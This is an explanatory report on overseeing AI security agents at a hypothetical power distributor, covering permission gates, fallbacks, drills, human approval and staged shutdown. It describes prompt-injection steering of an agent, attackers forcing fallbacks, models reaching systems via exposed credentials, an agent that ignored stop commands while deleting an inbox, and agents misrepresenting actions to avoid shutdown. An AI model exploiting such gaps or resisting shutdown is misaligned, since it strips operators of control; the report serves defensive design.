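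Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, which puts pressure on defenders to approve more actions. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) notes that software makers have issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody has yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. So an operator probably still has time to start with the narrowest catalogue of approved actions.

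### A safety shield around a learning system

Ghanem's October 2026 study uses a gate to limit the actions of an AI that continually adjusts a factory's defences. The system, ADS-OT, first estimates things it cannot observe directly, such as the probability that an attacker controls an engineer's workstation. These estimates form its "belief", b. A decision rule, π, then proposes an action, π(b). The system learns this rule through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward.

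A "safety shield", Σ, checks each proposal before anything happens:

executed action = π(b) if Σ(π(b), b) = 1; otherwise a safe default

The safe default might be to leave the defences as they are or only increase passive monitoring. The shield blocks active scans of fragile controllers, unauthorised changes to safety systems and any action that slows control traffic too much. During an emergency, it also blocks changes to how the network is divided unless someone has approved them in advance. The training reward includes a penalty for unsafe actions, but Ghanem does not rely on it, because "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them". The shield should also be simpler and more conservative than the learned rule, which is close to Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse it.

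All the results come from a simulated factory with 120 employees and 74 devices, including 12 industrial controllers. The attacker stole an engineer's password through phishing, logged in remotely and tried to reprogram a controller. Ghanem compared ADS-OT with three baselines across 1,000 attack episodes. The static baseline used the factory's existing defences, the risk-based one added monitoring at the most exposed points, and the rule-based one tightened defences when a signal crossed a fixed threshold.

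| Strategy | Attacks reaching the physical process | Mean time to detection | Mean time to containment | False positives per day | Burden index (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 24.7% | 196 min | 310 min | 9 | 22 |
| Static, risk-based | 13.1% | 134 min | 220 min | 13 | 31 |
| Rule-based | 7.1% | 86 min | 145 min | 22 | 44 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 51 min | 90 min | 11 | 36 |

The burden index combines analysts' workload, storage, computing and added delay. ADS-OT cut successful attacks by 86.6% compared with the static baseline, but the rule-based system is a more informative comparison because it also adapts. ADS-OT let through about half as many attacks as the rule-based system and produced half as many false positives.

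These results depend heavily on the simulation, which assumed representative training scenarios and reliable data from the gateways and workstations. Ghanem lists attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem. The study also provides little evidence of how well the shield works, because all four strategies obeyed the same hard safety limits and the results don't count the proposals that the shield blocked.

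Although the shield is independent of the learned rule, both use the belief b in the formula, which comes partly from data an attacker may be able to falsify. An attacker who faked an emergency might make the shield block the network change that would contain the intrusion. The distributor's gate would have the same problem if its only data on the state of the grid came from equipment the attacker controlled.

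Ghanem recommends first training the system away from the live plant, then using it only to give advice, and finally automating passive, reversible actions such as extra logging. High-impact actions would still need a person's approval unless staff had authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

### Shared credentials

A gate fails if the agent can act without going through it. An administrator might let the agent use an engineer's account to get it working quickly, or several programs might share one key. The network equipment then can't distinguish the agent's commands from legitimate ones, so the agent can bypass the gate. Martin reports that in most of the summer's incidents in which models under evaluation reached real systems, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

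A tester can look for ways around the agent's limits by collecting every key, password and open session that the agent's machine can read and trying each one against every system. None should give access beyond what the agent is allowed. The tester can also revoke the agent's credentials during a quiet period. If a backup program stops too, it was sharing a key with the agent. If the agent keeps working, it has credentials that the operator did not know about.

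Neither test shows whether the agent would use a password it happened to find. To test this, the distributor could put a fake administrator password in a log the agent reads and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. An alarm might also mean that a real intruder has found the password, which the distributor would want to know too.

### Harmless actions that combine into a harmful one

A gate that checks each request separately can approve a series of actions that are harmful together. Isolating one office computer is only a nuisance, but if the gate approved that request for every analyst's computer, nobody would be able to investigate an attack. Even a four-hour limit on each isolation achieves little if the agent can repeat the request as soon as the limit expires. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may chain actions in unexpected ways that turn minor errors into major problems.

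The operator cannot list every dangerous combination. With 400 office computers and 30 substation links, the distributor has 430 possible targets, which form about 92,000 pairs and 13 million groups of three. The operator can more easily limit totals and set conditions that must always hold, such as that at least three of the four analysts on shift have a working computer. The limits must apply to the whole network, because two agents with a limit of five each could isolate ten computers.

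A program can test these rules by sending long random sequences of requests to a copy of the gate connected to a simulated network, stopping whenever a required condition fails. Such rules make the gate harder to analyse because its decisions depend on earlier actions. Counting isolated computers from zero to five raises the number of cases from 192 to 1,152, which is still manageable. If the rules depend on which computers are offline, there are soon too many cases to test exhaustively.

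### An attacker who steers the AI within its permissions

The gate cannot stop an attacker who gets the agent to request an allowed action, because the request comes from the right agent, names an action in the catalogue and meets every condition. For example, an attacker could plant text that leads the agent to request a "benign" label.

Operators often test for this by planting such text themselves and counting how often the agent obeys. That measures the current model's resistance to the attacks the testers thought of. A stricter test replaces the model with a tester who sends requests under the agent's identity and tries to do as much damage as the gate allows. This gives a practical estimate of the worst case that does not depend on how well the model behaves. If the damage is unacceptable, the operator has to narrow the catalogue.

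At the distributor, this tester could keep five office computers offline but could not cut a substation link without persuading an engineer. The tester could also label every lower-risk alert "benign", which would be the most serious result.

Rechecking a random 5% of the roughly 624 alerts that the AI closes each day would help analysts catch intrusions it missed. They would review about 31 alerts a day, which would take one analyst around five hours. They would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of ten wrongly closed alerts from the same intruder (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only a 5% chance if the intruder had triggered a single alert.

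## Falling back to operation without AI

If random rechecks showed that the hypothetical distributor's agent had begun to miss attacks, the distributor would have to fall back to running its security operations centre without the agent, because narrowing the agent's permissions would not be enough. Control engineers have built fallbacks for complex, hard-to-verify controllers for decades, and much of their method applies to cyber defence.

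### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, treats it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

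- **An advanced controller** performs well but is too complex for anyone to verify.
- **A trusted controller** performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- **A monitor** watches the system and the advanced controller's commands, and gives control to the trusted controller when a command could lead to an unsafe state.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, while a checker prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item and confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct however bad the fast program is.

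The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Engineers use "runtime assurance" for the wider family of systems that check a controller during operation and step in when necessary. The controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

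A monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before something unsafe happens, while that controller can still recover. Engineers call the states in which it can "recoverable". A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres.

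### The timing condition

The car also covers ground before its brakes engage. If the monitor takes half a second to notice the wall and switch, the car travels another 10 metres, so the process has to start at least 35 metres away. In general, a fallback protects a system only if:

detection time + switching time + stabilising time < time until harm

The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 has an equivalent rule. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, a system must detect a fault and reach a safe state in less time than the fault would take to cause a hazardous event.

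Suppose the distributor's agent crashes. A monitor detects the crash within five minutes, fixed rules take over ten minutes later, and the analysts need another hour to catch up with the most urgent alerts. The fallback then takes 75 minutes in total, which is fast enough if an intruder needs four hours to get from an office computer to the control centre.

The result is different if the agent keeps running but starts labelling real attacks "benign". If nobody notices for two days, the total is over 49 hours, which gives the intruder plenty of time. Cutting the switching time from ten minutes to one would make almost no difference. The distributor would have to detect the problem sooner, or lengthen the time until harm by limiting what the agent and any intruder can reach.

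Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found the same weakness when they analysed AI coding agents inside a generic AI company. Delays in monitoring and intervention could make otherwise valid controls ineffective. They questioned, for example, whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast an agent acts. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among their five criteria for deploying AI in critical infrastructure.

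### What triggers the switch

Some triggers are easy to automate. A monitor can switch to the fallback when the agent stops responding, when the permission gate blocks an unusual number of its requests, or when the share of alerts it labels "benign" rises sharply. Analysts should also be able to switch by hand. None of these methods reliably detects an agent that has quietly become worse at recognising attacks.

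To decide when to switch off the agent, the distributor could plant ten test attacks among each day's alerts and count how many the agent misses. Suppose a healthy agent misses 5% of them. If a single miss triggered the fallback, the distributor would switch off a healthy agent on 40% of days (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the trigger were three misses in a day, that would happen on only about 1% of days, and an agent that misses half of all attacks would still have about a 95% chance of being caught on the first day. The test attacks have to look like real ones, or the results will be a poor guide to how well the agent detects real attacks.

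False alarms matter because people disable systems that interrupt them without good reason. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot predicted that pilots would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) likewise lists avoiding false deactivation among its safety goals for automated driving.

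### Why the return needs a stricter threshold

A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20°C and off above 20°C would switch constantly. Real thermostats leave a gap, for example by turning on at 19°C and off at 21°C. Engineers call this hysteresis. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) gives a ventilation example in which a damper opens fully when carbon dioxide exceeds 900 parts per million and steps back only after the level falls 100 parts per million below that threshold.

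An AI fallback needs a similar gap. Suppose the distributor's agent has deteriorated and now misses 25% of attacks. It would miss at least three of ten test attacks on 47% of days. If the distributor used that one threshold both to remove the agent and to restore it, the agent would go in or out of service about every other day, and analysts could lose track of an alert at each handover.

The distributor could instead keep the agent in "shadow mode" after a switch, where it labels alerts but the labels have no effect. The agent would return only if it missed at most one test attack on each of three consecutive days. A healthy agent would pass on its first attempt 76% of the time, but the deteriorated one would pass only 1.5% of the time.

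Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, apply the same logic to a small electricity network. A neural network controls the voltage, and a simple "droop" controller, a type long used in power systems, is the fallback. The monitor switches to the fallback if the neural network's next command could make the system unsafe within one time step, or leave it in a state from which the fallback could not recover. To switch back, it requires roughly:

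h ≥ m × η × |rate of change of h|

Here h is a safety score that is positive in safe states, η is the length of a time step, and m is the number of steps for which the system should stay clear of the switching point. If h changes by 2 units per second, a step lasts 0.1 seconds and m is 10, then h must be at least 2. In simulations, the design kept the network safe even when the researchers attacked the neural controller.

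A monitor can also be too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a monitor that underestimates what the trusted controller can recover from will switch to it too early and waste the advanced controller's abilities. Their method for a mobile robot calculates the recoverable states for current conditions and chooses among several trusted controllers. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, so computing time is a minor concern, at least in this setting.

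Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" systems, which return control as soon as the danger signal stops, from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate release condition. The distributor's fallback should be latched, and a person should approve the release, because good test results do not rule out that an attacker manipulated the agent and could do so again.

### From physical control to cyber defence

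The trusted controller would consist of fixed rules and the distributor's analysts. CISA and its partner agencies recommend updating existing safety and incident-response procedures to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. That seems better than a separate AI plan, because staff under pressure will use the procedures they already know.

But Simplex's strongest feature, its provable safety, does not extend to intrusions. Damare and colleagues can prove that their fallback keeps the voltage safe because voltage follows known equations. No known equations predict what an intruder will do, so the distributor cannot calculate the last moment at which its analysts could still recover. It has to use past intrusions and exercises to estimate the time until harm, and leave a generous margin.

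People also take over less smoothly than a droop controller does. An analyst who takes over has to work out what the agent was doing, which alerts it had closed and which computers it had isolated. The gate should keep a list of open actions that analysts can read without the agent. Timers must also run outside the agent, or a computer due to reconnect after four hours will stay offline if the agent stops.

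### The backlog at the distributor

Without the AI, the analysts would leave 624 alerts a day unreviewed for lack of time, and the backlog would reach 4,368 after a week.

Fixed rules can close some of the alerts. They might merge duplicates, close alerts caused by the distributor's own vulnerability scanner, and close the types that have least often been real attacks. If the rules removed 52% of alerts, the remaining 576 a day would be the most the analysts could handle, so a backlog from one busy morning would never clear. To keep analysts at about 80% of capacity, the rules would have to remove 62%, leaving 456 a day.

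Six alerts an hour per analyst may also be too high, because the agent probably gathers some of the evidence that analysts use. If they managed only five an hour without it, their daily capacity would fall to 480, and the rules would have to remove at least 60% of alerts for them to keep up.

Merging duplicates and closing scanner alerts loses little if the rules are accurate, but closing whole types of alert will hide some attacks. Suppose the distributor faces ten attacks a year and two of them would produce only alerts that the rules close. In a one-week fallback, the expected number of hidden attacks is 10/52 × 0.2, or about 0.04. The rules may even miss fewer attacks than the AI would, given how many the language model discarded in Canale's simulation.

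So when the agent is off for a short period, the distributor may lose more in response speed than in detection. The agent can isolate an infected office computer within seconds, while an analyst might not open the alert for an hour. To reduce that delay, the distributor could let the rules isolate office computers for a few unmistakable signs, such as a program encrypting files in bulk, with the same limit of five computers at once.

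The rules also can't interpret an alert in context. An agent might notice that a routine login came an hour after the same employee reported a stolen laptop. A rule will catch that only if someone thought of it beforehand. Nobody improves the rules while the AI is doing the work unless the operator assigns someone to do it.

### Shared dependencies

A fallback is useless if the same failure stops both it and the AI. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the trusted controller or the monitor, the physical system is no longer safe. Sha therefore lists "protection" among the properties engineers must verify, meaning that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. One of his solutions is to build the trusted controller in hardware, where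 operating-system faults cannot affect it.

The distributor's rules might share a cloud account, a login service or a log collector with the agent. If the log collector fails, neither the agent nor the rules receive any alerts, and the lack of alerts on the screens looks like a sign that nothing is wrong. One faulty update can also disable both security software and the computers needed to replace it, as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 showed. Thapa and colleagues warn that dependence on the same AI suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. A plan to borrow analysts from a neighbouring utility may therefore fail if both utilities use the same product.

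### An attacker who forces the switch

The estimate of 0.04 hidden attacks assumes that attacks and fallbacks coincide only by chance. An attacker who knows the triggers could make them coincide. For example, the attacker could plant text that makes the agent send forbidden requests until the monitor switches the agent off, then use techniques that produce only alerts that the rules close.

The attacker could also flood the analysts. If the rules leave 456 alerts a day and the attacker generates another 600 that the rules don't close, the analysts face 1,056, almost twice what they can handle. The distributor can group alerts by source, call in extra staff and have analysts check a random sample of what the rules close. It should also treat an unexplained switch to the fallback as a possible attack. It should not make the agent hard to switch off, because an attacker who controls the agent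 would benefit even more from that.

### What should happen by default

A system "fails closed" if it blocks everything when it breaks, and "fails open" if it lets everything through. Neither is right for every action. If the distributor's network cut all substation links whenever the agent failed, a software crash would leave the control room unable to monitor the substations. If the network instead reconnected every computer the agent had isolated, it would release any intruder the agent had contained.

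The distributor has to choose a default for each action in the catalogue:

- **Alert labels:** unlabelled alerts stay open, and the rules and analysts take them over.
- **Isolated office computers:** they stay offline until an analyst reviews them. This overrides the usual four-hour limit, which assumes that the analysts have time to look first.
- **Substation links:** they stay as they are, and a control-room engineer makes any change.

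These defaults favour containment when it would only leave a few employees idle, and continuity when containment would leave operators unable to monitor the grid. A hospital or an air-traffic centre might choose differently for its office computers. Containment also has a time limit, since five employees can wait a few hours for their computers but perhaps not a week.

### Lost skills

The analysts may also have become worse at the work they are supposed to take over. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

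The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, among other factors, the researchers still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

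The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have found less because they were tired. It fits that explanation that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the rate before AI was introduced. If the only change had been that doctors relied on the AI, the rate with AI should not have fallen. A different mix of patients could also have contributed, because the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after.

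The study therefore makes deskilling plausible but does not establish it, and three months is too short to show whether the effect grows or fades. It also examined a visual task that differs from reading security alerts. No comparable before-and-after study of security analysts seems to have been published.

Still, the distributor can protect its analysts' skills with little extra work. They would continue to read nearly half of all alerts, but mostly the higher-risk types, so their knowledge of the other types would fade first. The random 5% rechecks would give them some practice with those types, provided they judge each alert before seeing the AI's label. CISA and its partners suggest training plant staff to check AI output against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses.

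### Manual restoration in Ukraine

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid shows what operating by hand requires, although it did not involve AI. On 23 December, attackers took remote control of systems at three regional distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers.

The attackers also tried to hinder recovery. They wiped computers, cut backup power to control centres and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages. They overwrote the software in devices that relayed commands to substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. The companies sent crews to close them by hand.

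Zetter (2016), in Wired's *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*, reports that power returned within one to six hours. But more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully operational, and workers had to operate breakers manually at 16 substations. She notes that many US grid control systems lack manual backup, so recovery from a similar attack there could be harder.

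The Ukrainian companies could recover because the breakers had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them. The distributor could lose either without noticing. It might replace old switchgear with equipment that only accepts remote commands, or let experienced field staff retire without replacing them because the control room rarely needs them. Having few crews would also slow recovery. If each crew could reach and restore one substation an hour, three crews would need ten hours to restore all 30.

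### A switch-off drill

A switch-off drill would reveal most of these problems where a written plan would not, because the operator disables the AI on purpose and runs the service without it.

The distributor would revoke the agent's credentials at the gate and block its connection to the model. Telling the agent to pause would test whether it follows the instruction, not whether the service can run without it. A harder drill would also block the vendor's cloud service and the login system it shares with the fallback. During the drill, a separate team would plant ten simulated attacks, and an engineer would practise restoring a substation link with a crew on site. The manager in charge could end the drill if a real attack began, so that staff would not have to discover gaps in the rules during an emergency.

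The drill has to last long enough for a backlog to show. Suppose the rules remove only 45% of alerts when the distributor needs them to remove 52%. The analysts would then fall behind by 84 alerts a day, or 3.5 an hour. After two hours the backlog would be seven alerts, which is within the normal random variation in arrivals, but after 24 hours it would be 84, which is hard to mistake for chance. A full-day drill also covers the night shift and every handover.

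The distributor should set the pass marks beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. These are invented:

| What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time until the rules are closing alerts | 15 minutes or less |
| Longest wait for a higher-risk alert | One hour or less |
| Backlog after 24 hours | 24 alerts or fewer, one hour's work |
| Simulated attacks found | At least eight of ten |
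| Computers isolated before the drill | Analysts review all of them within four hours |
| Agent commands that take effect after the switch | None |
| Time for a crew to restore a substation link | Two hours or less |
| Return to AI operation | Three days of passing tests in shadow mode, then a person's approval |

A drill should count as failed if it misses even one mark, because a good score on one measure cannot make up for a bad score on another. Fast switching is of little use if the analysts find only three of ten attacks. A failed drill immediately gives the operator something to fix. How much confidence a series of passed drills justifies is a separate statistical question.

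The operator should hold the first drill in a quiet period with extra analysts on call. Later drills can be unannounced and use normal staffing, since a team that has prepared for a week will do better than the one on duty when the AI fails. Carlucci and colleagues found that routine variations in daily work can erode safeguards, so the operator should repeat the drill on a fixed schedule and after changes to the staff, the rules or the network.

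### How often operators run such drills

Little public evidence exists on how often operators run such drills, and what exists suggests they are rare. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a theCUBE Research study of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of those let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested any scenario involving an AI or agent incident. Eleven acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across their systems.

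Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share that had tested such a scenario could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. They also may not have run essential services, and an incident test may not involve switching the AI off. Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research compared the situation to older disaster-recovery tests, in which companies practised moving to a backup system but not moving back. An operator that doesn't practise moving back may find the restored agent working from outdated records.

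The North American grid reliability standard EOP-008 offers a model for regular tests. It requires transmission operators, among others, to test each year how they would handle losing their main control centre. They must time the transition to the backup and run on it for at least two continuous hours. A test of operating without AI could use the same annual schedule and timed transition, but two hours would be too short to reveal the distributor's backlog.

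## Human approval, veto and shutdown

A switch-off drill shows whether a service can run without its AI. In a real emergency, someone must also decide to stop the AI and be able to do it. Override covers three separate powers: approving or refusing an action before it happens, vetoing or reversing it within a set time, and shutting the whole system down. An operator may have one without the others. For example, an engineer who must approve every request to cut a substation link may still be unable to stop an agent that has bypassed the permission gate.

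### What each power needs

Approval, veto and shutdown differ most in what happens when nobody responds. An action that needs approval does not happen, an action subject to veto goes ahead or stays in force, and an agent that can be shut down keeps working. ASD's ACSC recommends all three kinds of control: approval at decision points, monitoring and interruption while a task runs, and the ability to reverse the task afterwards.

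At the hypothetical distributor, the requirements might look like this:

| | Approval | Veto or reversal | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An engineer lets the agent cut a substation link | An analyst reconnects an office computer | An analyst stops the agent |
| Information | Evidence for the action that does not come from the agent | Notice of the action and its effects so far | Signs that the agent is unreliable; the diagnosis can wait |
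| Time | Before the harm that the action should prevent | Before the effects become permanent | Before the agent's next harmful action |
| Authority | The engineer responsible for the link | Any analyst on shift | Any analyst on shift, without asking a manager |
| Channel | From the gate directly to the engineer | Direct access to the network switch | A separate account and network connection |

Stopping the agent should require less authority than restarting it. An unnecessary shutdown leaves the distributor with unread alerts for a few hours, but if an analyst has to wake a manager first, a necessary shutdown could come too late to help.

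How a stop command is delivered matters because an agent can ignore a message. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A stop command should work without the agent's cooperation because, as ASD's ACSC warns, agents can misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown.

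The distributor would put its stop button on a system where the agent has no account, and keep a phone number for when the network is down. A tester can disable the agent's machine, the office network and the login service one at a time, and check each time that an analyst can still stop the agent.

### When approval is fast enough

Approval prevents harm only if it comes in time. The condition resembles the one for a fallback:

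detection time + decision time + execution time < time until harm

Suppose an intruder has reached a substation's network. The agent takes one minute to detect the intruder, the control-room engineer takes 12 to decide whether to cut the link, and the network takes one to cut it. Those 14 minutes are short enough if the intruder needs 20 minutes to open a circuit breaker, but if the intruder needs only five, the link is cut nine minutes too late. Faster software would not help, because the decision alone takes 12 minutes. The engineer would have to decide in under three, which leaves little time to check the evidence.

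The average decision time can be misleading. In the 20-minute case, the engineer has to decide within 18 minutes. If one decision in ten takes longer than that, approval will fail in a tenth of such attacks, even if the average is under 18 minutes. The distributor should measure decision times with unannounced test requests, including some at night, and plan for slow decisions.

Requests can also queue. If two arrive together and one engineer handles both, the second decision comes after 25 minutes and the second link goes down after 26. An attacker could exploit this delay by provoking a false request just before the real attack.

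The alternative is a reversible action that takes effect immediately and expires unless a person confirms it. In the five-minute case, the gate would let the agent cut the link at minute 2 for up to 30 minutes. The engineer would decide at minute 13, or at minute 25 if another request came first, in either case before the cut expired. If the engineer did not respond, the link would reconnect at minute 32. To allow this, the distributor would have to change its action catalogue, which currently requires approval for every cut.

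This arrangement works only if the control centre can reconnect the link remotely. The agent also must not be able to extend the cut on its own, or it could keep the link down for days, half an hour at a time. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend time limits on autonomous action that only a human can extend.

A false alarm leaves the control room unable to monitor the substation for up to half an hour, which could be dangerous during a storm. If nobody answers the request, a real intruder regains access when the cut expires, so the gate should call a second engineer well before then. The method is unsuitable for actions that a timer cannot reverse, such as erasing a server.

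### Whether people really decide

Even timely approval is of little use if the approver agrees to everything. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence that contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products may have a much lower error rate, so these figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

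*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. In another 29, good advice led them to correct a mistake. The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiology results because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. The experts also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. Under time pressure, they did not give in to wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

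The size of the bias seems to depend on who is reviewing and how much effort a correction takes:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.
- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Since nobody assigned people to West Point at random, the cause could be training or selection.
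- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result.

The distributor's engineers should do better than online workers because they are experts with a stake in the result. But the radiologists were also experts, and experience reduced their errors but did not eliminate them.

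### What AI developers have measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

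Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The more informative measure is how often reviewers reject requests they should reject.

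Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Human testers refused only six commands that the automated reviewer had let through. Together, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), so the testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. But the testers were working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the automated reviewer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

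Yan tested 113 people without a professional software background on a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually let through about 40% of these excessive actions, while those who set standing rules beforehand let through about 60%. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until the agent made a request, which they then usually approved. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval. An operator could make the same mistake by marking most of its action catalogue "ask a person" without deciding what that person should refuse.

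### Why people approve too much

The number of approval requests is part of the problem. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have interrupted the user for approval. Reviewing them would take 144 hours at 12 minutes each, or two hours at ten seconds each, but a person can't check much in ten seconds. The OpenAI team also found that the interruptions lead users to give the agent full access or to write overly broad rules.

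Many approval requests also contain too little information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a bare command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of problems with agents, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

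People seem to engage more when they have something meaningful to judge. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste rather than safety concerns, but the rejections show that users read the plans.

As users gain experience, they also rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps over the same range of experience. This could be a sensible way to supervise, but many interruptions were unrelated to safety. In 17% of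 them, for example, the agent was slow or stuck.

For the distributor, this evidence favours making few approval requests and stating the consequences of each clearly. The engineer's screen could state that the cut would leave a named substation without remote control for 30 minutes, instead of displaying a command. It could also show the original network records alongside the agent's explanation. The engineer would record a judgement of those records before reading the explanation.

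The distributor should then plant wrong requests among the real ones and count how many the engineers refuse. The software behind the gate must not carry out a planted request even if someone approves it. Refusing all of ten planted requests would be encouraging, but engineers who wrongly approve a quarter of such requests would still do so about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

### Shutting an agent down

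If the agent itself has become unreliable, refusing its requests one by one is too slow. The distributor would shut it down in this order:

1. **Revoke credentials.** The login system stops accepting the agent's keys, and the gate refuses its requests. This step comes first because it takes seconds and affects the agent wherever it is running. But some systems do not check again after they have issued an access token, so a token that lasts an hour may keep working for an hour.
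2. **Cut the network path.** A firewall blocks the agent's machines, which ends any sessions that are still open. It must leave the operator's own management connection in place, or staff will have to walk to the machines for the next step.
3. **Halt the processes.** Staff stop the agent's software and any program that would restart it automatically. If they can, they save the machine's memory first for the investigation. When the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the distributor can halt only its own part of the system, so the first two steps matter more.
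4. **Find actions still in progress.** Halting the agent does not cancel a command it has already sent or a job it has scheduled for 3 a.m. Staff go through the gate's list of open actions and decide whether to finish, cancel or reverse each one. Finishing is sometimes safer, because an interrupted software update can leave a device unusable.
5. **Find sub-agents.** The agent may have started other agents to do parts of its task, possibly on other machines. Staff have to trace each one, revoke any credentials it holds and stop it.

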